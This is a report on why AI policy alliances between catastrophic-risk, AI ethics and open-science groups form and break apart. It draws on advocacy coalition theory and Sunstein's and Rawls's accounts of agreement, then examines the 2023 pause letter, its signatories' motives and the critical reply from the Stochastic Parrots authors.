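# AI policy alliances that broke apart: the pause letter, open model weights, the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and the fight over federal preemption

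## What counts as an alliance, and what counts as a break

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence have different reasons for wanting it. Some fear that advanced systems will escape human control or help somebody kill large numbers of people. Others object to harms that existing systems cause, such as discrimination against job applicants. Since 2023 these groups have repeatedly worked together on a letter, a clause or a bill, and several of these alliances have publicly broken up.

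A narrow alliance is a set of actors who coordinate publicly on one limited aim for different reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes an early case, in which activists, lawyers and institutions worked together for years to regulate military AI. They included the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. Some worried about AI as it was and others about what it might become, but they could ask for international rules without agreeing on which worry was greater.

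### The actors

Catastrophic-risk groups are organisations mainly concerned that advanced AI could cause mass harm or escape human control. Their research field, AI safety, draws on safety engineering and on Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the field's researchers as having stressed technical guarantees, for instance that a system will stay reliable in conditions unlike those of its training.

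AI ethics groups are organisations and scholars concerned mainly with present harm, such as discrimination, labour abuse and concentrated corporate power. They have prioritised fairness, accountability and transparency. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), their field grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms and gained strength once companies and governments put systems into use and the harms became visible.

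The divide between the two communities shapes what governments and firms mean by "responsible AI", and so which risks they deal with and which they leave aside, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). The paper expresses doubt that the communities could merge, because they prioritize different problems and sources of funding, or that they should, since a forced synthesis might dilute independent lines of research. A narrow alliance requires much less than a merger, because its members need only one problem in common and can keep their own worldviews and institutions.

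The labels are rough, and some scholars work on both sides. *Studying People to Study AI* summarises work by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who distinguish four kinds of relation between the camps, namely radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Groups that confront or ignore one another will seldom form an alliance.

Open-science advocates are researchers, companies and foundations that want models, code and data to be freely available. Their main cause in these disputes is open weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run or modify it. Nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, which is why one group sees a release as a public good and another sees it as a permanent hazard.

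There are AI companies on every side of these disputes. Some publish their model weights, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access, and a rule that burdens one kind of business may not affect the other. Labour unions and child-safety groups have missions broader than AI and usually want something specific from a bill, such as job protections or limits on what a chatbot may say to a minor. Legislators have the authority to make law, and the other groups try to influence how they use it.

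Much of the dispute concerns two legal devices, compute thresholds and preemption. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations, above which a rule applies. Lawmakers use it as a stand-in for a model's capability because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the finished system. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The federal law may replace the state rules with a national standard, or it may remove them and put little in their place.

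### Three tiers of belief

Political scientists have studied alliances of this sort for decades, mostly in environmental policy. The advocacy coalition framework (ACF), which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith first published in 1988, explains policy as the product of rival coalitions whose members share beliefs. According to Gabehart and Weible (2023) in the *Encyclopedia of Public Policy*, a coalition can include citizen activists, advocacy groups and government agencies. Coalitions operate within a "policy subsystem", the specialists who regularly try to influence one field in one territory, such as Californian water policy.

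Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, sort beliefs into three tiers. Deep core beliefs are general values and assumptions that span most fields, such as how to rank liberty against equality, whose welfare comes first, and what governments should do and what they should leave to markets. People acquire them largely in childhood and rarely give them up.

Policy core beliefs apply such values to one whole policy field. They include views on which problems are most serious, what causes them and who should have authority over them. These beliefs are also very hard to change, but they do not follow automatically from the deep core. A conservative who generally prefers markets may accept heavy regulation of water pollution, because markets plainly fail there.

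Secondary beliefs are about details, such as the rules of a single programme, its budget or the state of a problem in one place. They change most easily because narrow questions take less evidence and fewer people to settle.

In AI policy, beliefs about the proper role of government belong to the deep core. Whether discrimination today matters more than a possible catastrophe is a policy core question, and whether a rule should start at 10^25 or 10^26 operations is a secondary one. Rivals can sometimes agree on secondary questions. Sabatier and Weible point out that in the Lake Tahoe Basin, people who want to develop land and people who want to preserve it might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes that erode badly.

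Sabatier and Weible define an advocacy coalition as actors who share policy core beliefs and coordinate to some real degree. Coordination can be strong, where members make a common plan and carry it out, or weak, where they watch what their allies do and adjust. Members of a narrow alliance coordinate but don't share all of the policy core beliefs, so the framework's hypotheses about coalition stability may not apply to them unchanged.

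An AI company or a legislator may leave an alliance without changing their beliefs about AI, because self-interest and party politics can also affect what they do. Sabatier and Weible cite Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair's study of offshore oil leasing, which found that self-interest mattered more to organisations with an economic motive than to those with an ideological one. Sabatier and Weible also cite Nohrstedt, who found that actors gave up some policy core beliefs for party unity and votes.

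A coalition can agree on a policy and still be divided from the start, as a dispute over marine reserves in California shows. Weible and Sabatier (2005), in *Comparing Policy Networks*, studied the people trying to influence California's Marine Life Protection Act, under which the state planned a series of protected areas along its coast. They found one coalition for the reserves and one against. Commercial and recreational fishers made up most of the opposition and agreed firmly about the reserves. But they disagreed about the causes of the problem, which is a policy core question, and they coordinated in different patterns, so the opposition contained two sub-coalitions. In the dispute as a whole, policy core beliefs predicted who allied and coordinated with whom better than they predicted who exchanged advice and information.

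Despite the disagreement, commercial and recreational fishing organisations worked together in a joint association, the California Fisheries Coalition. After the state designated 29 protected areas on its central coast, MPA News, a newsletter on marine reserves, asked two people for the fishing sectors' views, and one was the coalition's manager, Vern Goehring. A disagreement over causes makes an alliance vulnerable, but the alliance can still last a long time.

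An observer who asked each group only whether it favoured the reserves would have seen a single bloc. Sabatier and Weible advise researchers to ask about as many policy core beliefs as they can. They write that two or three are enough to tell rival coalitions apart, but that disagreement on the others often explains the subdivisions within a coalition.

The fishers are an imperfect model for AI policy in one respect. They were opposing a proposal, and people can oppose the same thing without agreeing on an alternative. Partners who ask for a new law have to agree on what goes into it, and later on whether to accept each amendment.

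### Agreement without shared reasons

Narrow allies reach what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result, and usually on some modest reason for it, without agreeing on a fundamental principle. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein 1994) gives the example of protecting endangered species. The same statute can have the support of one person who believes that people have obligations to nature, another who wants stable ecosystems, and a third who hopes that some obscure species will yield a medicine.

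Such agreements can be more or less general. People may share a broad principle but disagree about cases, as when they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators do something similar when they tell an agency to make regulation "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave people who had no part in the bargain to work out what that means. People may also share a mid-level principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination by government, without agreeing on the theory of equality behind it or on whether it permits affirmative action. Sunstein focuses on agreement about particular outcomes. People can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and that a certain defendant broke it, without having a theory of criminal punishment.

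People who sign an open letter calling for AI to be "safe" have agreed on a broad principle, and they may learn what each of them meant by it only when somebody drafts a bill. Supporters of a bill with a numerical threshold know what outcome they are backing, but their agreement doesn't show how they will treat the next bill.

Sunstein developed the idea for courts. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein 1995) presents the practice as a source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to respect one another. But judges must decide the cases in front of them and keep working together afterwards, while advocacy groups can walk away, and their members or donors may prefer that they do. It is therefore an open question whether the practice works as well outside the courtroom, although Stix and Maas proposed in 2021 that the rival camps in AI policy adopt it.

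Two of the philosopher John Rawls's ideas are easy to confuse with Sunstein's. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could support the same principles of justice from one generation to the next. In an overlapping consensus, each party endorses the principles for its own moral reasons. His model case combines believers whose faith leads them to toleration, followers of a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and people who find the political principles sufficient without any wider doctrine.

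A modus vivendi is a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. For example, two states with opposed interests may sign a treaty because neither would gain by violating it, but either may pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change. Rawls gives toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century as another example. Both faiths then held that a ruler had a duty to repress heresy, so whichever became dominant would have stopped tolerating the other.

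Rawls tests an agreement by imagining that one party grows strong enough to do without the others. If that party would still support the terms, the agreement was an overlapping consensus. If it would drop them, the agreement was a modus vivendi, or truce. Some political theorists think Rawls judges truces too harshly, and point to formal models in which rational, self-interested citizens keep cooperating even as power shifts.

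Sunstein writes in a footnote that Rawls is mainly interested in how people who disagree about particulars can still agree on abstractions, while his own interest is the reverse. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) also treats the two ideas as related but different. Sunstein's term describes how deep an agreement goes, while Rawls's pair of terms describes why the parties keep to it, so both can apply to the same agreement.

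Rawls's consensus concerns the basic institutions of a democracy, but his test is also useful for much smaller agreements, such as an alliance over a bill. Suppose a catastrophic-risk group accepts a clause against discrimination to win the support of AI ethics groups. If it would keep the clause even when it could write the whole law alone, its partners have little to fear from its growing influence. Otherwise, they should expect trouble once it no longer needs them.

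### Four outcomes that people call a split

Journalists and campaigners use "split" for at least four different outcomes. The clearest is defection, in which an organisation publicly joins an alliance and then turns against the shared aim itself, for example by endorsing a bill and later lobbying for a veto.

Partners may instead divide over the next step. For example, they may all still support the letter they signed, but one now wants a licensing law and another thinks licences would hand the market to the largest companies. They then campaign against each other, although none of them has broken a promise.

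Sometimes an expected partner never joins. For example, an AI ethics organisation might decline to sign a letter written by a catastrophic-risk group, and the press reports a rift among critics of the industry. An alliance can also lapse because its members won what they wanted or lost it for good, and the staff go back to other work.

This report counts only defection and division over the next step as breaks. In both, a partner that had joined publicly opposes, leaves or undercuts the shared aim or its next step. A group that has criticised catastrophic-risk organisations for years and refuses to sign their letter is behaving consistently, and counting its refusal as a break would make alliances look more fragile than they are. Refusals are instead evidence about why some alliances never form. A lapse is not a break either, because it is the ordinary end of an agreement that only ever covered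 one outcome.

Some cases are harder to classify because bills change between introduction and the final vote, and a partner may leave when an amendment removes the clause it joined to support. The fairest standard is the aim the partners stated when they joined. By that standard, the partner who leaves has kept to the original agreement, so the departure is hardly a betrayal. It still counts as a break because the alliance has divided over whether to accept a different agreement.

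Individuals and organisations also need separate entries. A scientist who signs a letter does not commit her employer, so her signature does not make the company a defector if it later fights the letter's demands. An organisation that stops mentioning a bill has not broken with its allies until it acts in public. This rule will miss some quiet departures, but the alternative is to guess what people think in private.

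Former partners' claims about one another also call for caution. Sabatier and Weible describe a "devil shift", the tendency of political actors to see their opponents as less trustworthy, more evil and more powerful than they probably are. They are describing rival coalitions, but there is little reason to expect former allies to be more charitable. A group's account of why its partner left is weaker evidence than what that partner published at the time.

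## What theory and observers expected before 2023

The reasons an alliance broke usually look obvious afterward, so what people wrote beforehand is a fairer test. Political scientists had published general hypotheses about which allies stay together, and a few AI researchers had asked whether people who worry about different harms could cooperate.

### Stable allies and negotiable details

In the ACF hypotheses listed in Sabatier and Weible's appendix, Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected allies and opponents in a major controversy over policy core beliefs to stay much the same for about a decade. They expected members of a coalition to largely agree on the policy core and to agree less on secondary matters. Under pressure, an actor would give up secondary beliefs before admitting any weakness in the policy core.

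In AI policy, a catastrophic-risk group would therefore be expected to accept a higher compute threshold or a later deadline long before it accepts that catastrophe is a minor concern, and an AI ethics group to bargain over the size of a fine before it agrees that discrimination can wait.

Narrow alliances cut across the coalitions that the stability hypothesis describes. If people's basic loyalties last a decade, partners who join forces for one bill will probably return to their usual allies afterwards.

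In 1993 the founders added the hypothesis that leaders of "purposive" groups, which exist to promote a cause, have less freedom in what they say and support than leaders of "material" groups, which exist to promote economic interests. A company could back a bill and later oppose it because an amendment had raised its costs, but a campaigning organisation that did the same would have to explain itself to the members who joined because of its beliefs.

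In *Evaluating the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier (1994) reviewed six case studies on Canadian education and on American transport, telecommunications, water, environmental and energy policy. They judged that the studies generally supported the framework but also gave reasons to revise it. This early evidence was an easy test of the framework because they had solicited the studies themselves.

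In a 1993 chapter, Jenkins-Smith and Gilbert St. Clair studied offshore oil leasing in the United States from 1969 to 1986. Schlager (1995) reports in *Policy making and collective action* that they found two stable and directly opposed coalitions, one of environmental groups and one of oil companies. Members of each coalition shared views on leasing, environmental regulation and the role of coastal states. Federal agencies stood between the two and moved towards one side or the other over time. These shifts coincided with outside events, such as Jimmy Carter's election as president and the oil crises of 1973–74 and 1979–80. By analogy, officials and legislators in an AI alliance would be more likely to shift position than campaigners.

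A longer study supported only half of the theory. In *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process* (2004), Zafonte and Sabatier coded organisations' testimony on car pollution from 1963 to 1989. They found that coalitions of interest groups, legislators, local governments and agencies stayed relatively stable through the 1973–74 oil embargo and the 1980 elections, but found little support for the idea that broad beliefs are more stable than narrow ones. If they are right, allies may hold to details as firmly as to principles, and an alliance could break over where to set a threshold.

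### Common enemies and the devil shift

Sabatier and Weible attribute the devil shift, the habit of exaggerating an opponent's malice and power, to two psychological causes. People interpret new information through beliefs they already hold, so two sides can read the same report and each conclude that the other is arguing in bad faith. People also feel losses more strongly than gains, so they remember defeats better than victories. Someone who remembers mostly defeats and distrusts the people who inflicted them will tend to overestimate those people's power.

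Everyone who wants a law benefits if it passes, whether or not they helped, so each has a reason to let the others do the work. Sabatier and Weible used the devil shift to explain how allies overcome this free-rider problem, as Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith had in a 1999 chapter. People who think they face a powerful and malicious opponent will exaggerate how much they would lose if it won, which makes pooling resources with allies seem more worthwhile. Sabatier and Weible added that shared beliefs and trust make cooperation easier, and that allies can coordinate loosely with little effort. They acknowledged that no empirical study had tested any of these explanations.

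They were writing about like-minded allies, so applying their argument to narrow alliances is a further step. If fear of an opponent can overcome free riding, it can plausibly also unite people who agree on little else. Such an alliance should weaken once the opponent has lost, or once one partner sees another as more dangerous than the opponent.

According to Sabatier and Weible, coalitions have more incentive to include others, compromise and share information where major change requires broad consensus, as in Switzerland, Austria and the Netherlands. The United States also requires broad support for major reforms, but a group that dislikes a committee amendment can still take its case to the other chamber, the governor, Congress or the courts. Sabatier and Weible conclude that negotiators should include difficult parties from the start, because a dissatisfied group can wreck an agreement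 later.

### Why shared beliefs may not be enough

Schlager objected that the ACF explained beliefs in detail but barely explained cooperation. In the offshore oil study, she pointed out, environmental groups counted as a coalition because they expressed similar views. Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair had not shown that the groups acted together, and had linked the agencies' changes of position to oil shocks and new presidents. Organisations that agree about AI may likewise never plan together, share money or meet.

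To fill the gap, Schlager borrowed from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources without a government to make them do so. Ostrom listed conditions under which individuals are likely to organise:

- Most of them believe that they will suffer harm unless the rules change.
- The proposed change will affect most of them in similar ways.
- They value benefits that continue into the future.
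- It costs them little to get information, change the rules and enforce them.
- They already have some trust and a habit of returning favours.
- Their number is small and stable.

Drawing on Ostrom, Schlager argued that for a coalition to last, members' benefits should be in proportion to what they contribute, and members must be able to monitor one another and punish cheating. Otherwise each member is always tempted to pursue its own interest at the group's expense.

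Several of these conditions are hard to meet in AI policy. A rule on open weights, for example, would affect some AI companies differently from others. There is no way to discipline the thousands of signatories of an open letter, whereas half a dozen organisations that draft a bill together can at least watch each other. However, Ostrom derived the conditions from work on shared natural resources, and Schlager claimed only that they might apply more widely.

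William Riker gave a different reason to expect partners to leave or be dropped. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) he proposed the size principle, which holds that when one side's gain is the other's loss, and the players are rational, know enough about each other and can bargain over the winnings, they will form coalitions just large enough to win. Any additional member takes a share of the winnings without changing the result. If a bill needs 41 votes in a chamber of 80 and its sponsor has 50, the sponsor can lose nine votes and still pass it, and so has little reason to keep a clause that only those nine wanted.

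Real sponsors seldom know their vote count so exactly, and a bill that might be vetoed needs extra votes. Riker's principle also fits letters poorly. Adding a signature takes the organisers almost no effort and makes the letter more impressive, so they have good reason to collect as many as they can. Riker's logic therefore implies large alliances behind statements and smaller ones behind laws, with some partners leaving between the statement and the law.

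### Alliances in young policy fields

Most of the ACF's hypotheses concern mature fields. Sabatier and Weible call a field mature when its participants see themselves as a community with its own expertise, and when agencies, interest groups and research institutions have had specialised units in it for a long time. They give Putah Creek in California as a borderline case, because agencies had long had staff for the creek's water policy but interest groups and researchers had worked on it for only five to eight years.

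AI policy was still new in most places before 2023, and the usual account of coalitions, in which like-minded actors coordinate for years, may fit it badly. Weible and Henry write in *Advocacy Coalitions* that this account applies best to established issues and to intense, sustained conflicts. Ingold, Wiget and colleagues suggest in *New issues on the agenda*, a 2023 conference draft, that most actors in a new field don't yet have well-formed beliefs, and that coalitions may emerge without clear boundaries. They note that some scholars speak of "coalitions of convenience", a phrase they credit to a 2015 work by Strich.

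Ingold and colleagues expected participants in an established field to coordinate mostly with people who share their beliefs. In a new field, they expected about as much coordination between groups with different beliefs as within them. They set out to test this on fracking, pesticide risks, antimicrobial resistance and food waste in Switzerland. Their draft dates from 2023, too late to be an early forecast, but the idea behind it is much older. The title of Sabatier and Anne Brasher's 1993 study of environmental policy at Lake Tahoe describes a move "from vague consensus to clearly-differentiated coalitions".

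Ingold and colleagues distinguish new issues that an existing field absorbs from those that lead to a new field. When a field absorbs an issue, its old beliefs and patterns of cooperation are likely to reappear. If legislators treated AI as one more question of technology policy, one would expect the same alliances as in disputes over privacy and competition. If AI became its own field, there would be more unusual partnerships at first and more sorting into camps later.

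There is also reason to expect alliances to grow closer, because partners who work together may change one another's beliefs. Gronow and colleagues found some support for this in 2021. Kammerer and Ingold (2025), in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*, compared surveys of Swiss climate policy from 2004–05, 2010–11 and 2021–22 with positions that the same actors took in public consultations. Actors chose partners who shared their beliefs, whether policy core beliefs or only secondary ones, and working together made partners' policy core beliefs more alike.

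On this evidence, a narrow alliance could turn into a lasting coalition. But the Swiss actors had almost two decades and a political system with strong norms of compromise, while partners in AI policy have often had a few months.

### What AI researchers expected

The AI researchers who wrote about the divide between near-term and long-term concerns before 2023 mostly thought it was smaller than it looked. Seth Baum's 2018 paper in *AI & Society* proposed to reconcile "presentists", who focused on near-term AI, with "futurists", who focused on long-term AI. He thought the more important division was between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that splitting the debate into two camps was a mistake, because the near-term and long-term problems are connected.

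Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the labels hid several separate questions. As Stix and Maas summarise them, researchers differ over how capable the systems in question are, what impacts they will have, and how certain and extreme those impacts are. Views on each question fall along a spectrum, so someone may be near one end on one question and in the middle on another. This suggested that alliances could form among people who were close on the question that mattered for a particular policy.

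Stix and Maas made the fullest case for cooperation in 2021. They assumed that a community has much more influence on policy when it is united than when it is split into many subgroups. They also thought time was short, since people's ways of framing AI would harden and the political mood might turn against regulation. If the two camps quarrelled in public, they warned, policymakers might start to treat them as competing interest groups rather than as experts with a common agenda. They added that a perceived split can become self-fulfilling even when it rests on a misunderstanding.

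They supported this with three episodes from other technologies. In nanotechnology, a 2003 public debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left a lasting, simplified picture of a divided field, and researchers missed a chance to promote responsible development together. In genetic engineering, scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for work with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. Some scholars argue that the meeting's openness helped inform later debate among the public and policymakers.

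The third episode was missile defence. Early attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, had failed. In the 1950s and 1960s a group of technical and social scientists came together to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems. They stayed in close agreement on concrete policy goals and built links to American policymakers and Soviet scientists. Their work prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

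The examples give only limited support for narrow alliances, because neither group closely resembles an alliance between people who disagree about which dangers are real. The opponents of missile defence shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked, which they spread to officials, so they agreed on reasons as well as results. The scientists at Asilomar were setting standards for their own research. Stix and Maas say only that division "may have contributed" to the poor result in nanotechnology.

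Stix and Maas then asked what divided the two AI camps. The camps disagreed partly about evidence and method, such as how much uncertainty to tolerate before acting and what counts as an argument about a future risk. Some researchers see the failures of present systems as small-scale examples of the difficulty of controlling advanced ones, while others think the comparison is unwarranted. Stix and Maas accepted that disagreements about acceptable uncertainty might be hard to resolve.

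Stix and Maas thought practical disagreements mattered more. People who care about the long term may neglect present harms because they expect the effects to fade. Stix and Maas replied that present harms can leave society more vulnerable later, and that effects on surveillance, jobs and warfare will probably grow as systems improve. Others may think it pointless to make policy now for systems that don't exist. Stix and Maas believed few people held this view strongly, and that current research and policy might stay useful for longer than sceptics assumed. They therefore judged many of the barriers to cooperation "not all that strong".

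In their introduction and conclusion, Stix and Maas name normative disagreement, meaning disagreement about values, as a source of division, but they never examine it in their survey of the sources. This omission is important because, in the ACF, beliefs about whose welfare counts and which values come first are among the hardest to change. They also describe their account as a sketch that interviews or opinion surveys would improve. And they wrote about two communities of scholars, whereas a bill also attracts companies, unions and politicians.

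They proposed that the camps make incompletely theorized agreements where two conditions held. First, the underlying disagreement had to look intractable, either because it was unlikely to be settled soon or because there was too little time to argue it through. Second, both sides had to want to address the same urgent practical problem. They suggested agreements on military AI, disinformation, protection from manipulation and surveillance, and norms for publishing research that others might misuse. On publication norms, one camp might worry about criminals and abuse of vulnerable people, and the other about the open development of far more advanced systems.

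Stix and Maas acknowledged that such an agreement could prove brittle, because partners who haven't examined their differences don't know where the agreement ends. A new question might make it "suddenly break down" for one side or both. They also saw it as a stopgap, and warned that partners who rushed to agree on one policy might cut short a discussion that would have led them both to prefer another. They conceded that their advice depended on AI policy being urgent, which others might dispute.

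Stix and Maas worried most about vague agreements. If the parties agreed only that developers should act responsibly, they would have no policy and would also have stopped debating the principles. Stix and Maas called this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario". They proposed tying each agreement to a specific goal, such as certification with named safety tests.

Some critics were far less hopeful. In 2021 the philosopher Émile Torres, writing in *Aeon*, called longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, a dangerous ideology. In late 2022 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in *Wired* that wealthy donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had shaped AI research in ways that harmed marginalised groups. Readers who accepted these criticisms saw the other camp's money and values as part of the problem.

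Neither essay forecast what would happen to alliances. If their arguments persuaded AI ethics scholars, those scholars would most likely have refused to join an alliance in the first place. The brittleness that Stix and Maas described is closer to a prediction that alliances would break apart.

### Predictions that events could refute

None of these authors had a particular AI letter or bill in mind, so applying their claims to one takes some interpretation. The years below show when each idea appeared in print.

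1. 1962, Riker: Sponsors who are sure of winning will drop concessions to partners they no longer need. It would count against this if sponsors with votes to spare kept paying for more support.
2. 1988 to 1993, the ACF's founders: Organisations that disagree in 2023 about which AI harms matter most will still disagree in 2033, and most will have the same allies. Frequent changes of side within a few years would be early evidence against it.
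3. 1988 to 1993, the ACF's founders: Partners will compromise on thresholds, deadlines and penalties before they compromise on which harms matter or who should have authority. A break over a number, between partners who agree on those larger questions, would contradict this.
4. 1993, the ACF's founders: Companies will change their public position on a bill more readily than campaigning groups will. The claim fails if campaigning groups reverse themselves as often.
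5. 1993, Sabatier and Brasher: Broad early agreement on AI will give way to distinct coalitions as the field matures. An alliance that kept its original breadth from a general statement through to a detailed law would be a counterexample.
6. 1995, Schlager: Shared beliefs will not hold an alliance together if it is large, its members bear unequal costs and nobody can monitor them. Several such alliances lasting for years would refute this.
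7. 1999, Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith: Alliances will form when partners face an opponent that they see as powerful and malicious, and by extension will loosen when the threat recedes. A break while the threat was still growing would count against the extension.
8. 2021, Stix and Maas: The near-term and long-term camps can cooperate on specific policies despite their differences, and agreements on specific policies will achieve more than agreements on broad principles. If no joint campaign appeared, or if alliances behind detailed bills achieved no more than general statements did, they were wrong.
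9. 2021, Stix and Maas: When an alliance does fail, the cause will often be a question that the partners had never discussed. This would be wrong if most breaks followed disagreements that the partners had openly acknowledged when they joined.

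## The pause letter and the extinction statement, 2023

In March 2023 thousands of people who disagreed about what makes AI dangerous signed the same open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a more capable model called GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly.

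The laboratories were supposed to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts, so that systems built to them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could go on. The letter's requests to policymakers included new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic media, auditing, liability for harm and public money for safety research. An AI ethics group could have supported many of these requests. The letter's reasons for a pause were also mixed. It asked whether machines should flood the media with propaganda and take away fulfilling jobs, and whether people should build minds that might one day replace them.

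The letter gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that a compute threshold could define the pause, but didn't propose a number. It also didn't name anyone to verify the pause, and it conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months. The Institute published its detailed policy recommendations on 12 April, after the early signatories had signed the letter.

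Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories saw it only when they were asked to sign. Partners who draft a bill together discover their disagreements as they negotiate its clauses, but most of the letter's signatories took no part in negotiating its text.

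The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and engineers from Meta and Google, according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* (2023). Emad Mostaque, founder of the AI company Stability AI, also signed. The total is uncertain. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who studied the signatories that spring, wrote that more than 50,000 people had signed in under two months, while the Institute's own page later showed 31,810.

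Some of the early signatures were false. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relays a report that they included those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Chinese president Xi Jinping. The Institute blamed people who had added names maliciously after the letter leaked on social media, and began verifying signatures.

### Why people signed

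The best evidence on signatories' motives comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through a form. Interviewees approved the way the paper presented their views. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

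Struckman and Kupiec write that "a few" of the people they heard from shared the letter's concern with existential risk, while "many" were far more preoccupied with present problems. They also report that a large majority did not envisage the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warned about. They don't give a count by motive, so their evidence shows that the second group was larger but not what share of signatories feared extinction.

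Few respondents said they agreed with most of the letter, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". He signed because he saw it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders admitted that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong, but he expected the names at the top to attract attention.

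Almost nobody expected the pause to happen. Respondents wanted to reach companies, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, said that regulators would change things but a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, would have been content for the moratorium to fail if the public paid more attention to the risks.

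Their worries covered most of the AI ethics agenda. Respondents talked about misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies, and most interviewees raised job losses. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, who had sued Meta over their dismissal days before the letter came out. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued instead that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity.

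These people agreed that AI needed significant regulation, but not on what kind. Koppel thought it unsafe to develop any system more powerful than GPT-4. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, and asked for the power to inspect training data and methods. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry that did not restrict research. Phillip Isola of MIT, a lifelong supporter of open source, had become uncomfortable about releasing such models openly. The question of open release would soon divide other signatories.

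The sample has weaknesses. About one in four of the people contacted replied, and the Institute had personally approached many of the early signatories, who may differ from the thousands who added their names online later. The interviews also took place after weeks of public criticism, which gave academics a reason to distance themselves from the more dramatic passages. The answers still refute the assumption that everyone who signed feared extinction.

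They also show that the agreement was thinner than the kind Sunstein described, because many people who signed the letter neither shared its reasons nor expected its result. These signatories shared a wish for caution and public attention. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Institute and was the letter's main organiser, described a similar aim to Albergotti (2023) in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He said he never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

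By that measure the alliance did well. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found that AI development was still moving fast, but that the letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI. It is harder to say how much of that change the letter caused, since ChatGPT was reaching a mass audience in the same months.

### The critics who stayed out

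The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, published a joint reply to the letter on 31 March. DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, hosts the text.

The four agreed with some of the recommendations and pointed out that they had themselves proposed watermarking in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the useful parts. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" misleads people into trusting a chatbot's output as if a thinking being had produced it, and shifts responsibility from the companies to the product. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm.

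They named three current harms that they said the letter did not address:

- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few firms.
- Synthetic media are spreading rapidly, which reproduces oppression and damages the supply of reliable information.
- Power is concentrating in a few hands, which makes social inequality worse.

These critics of the pause letter asked for a law that would make developers document and disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them accountable for what their products generate. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not decide the future of AI, but they didn't want academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley to decide it either. They wanted a voice for the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls, moderators traumatised by the material they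 filter, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers. They also rejected the letter's suggestion that society needs time to "adapt", because they saw the race to build larger models as a choice companies were making for profit.

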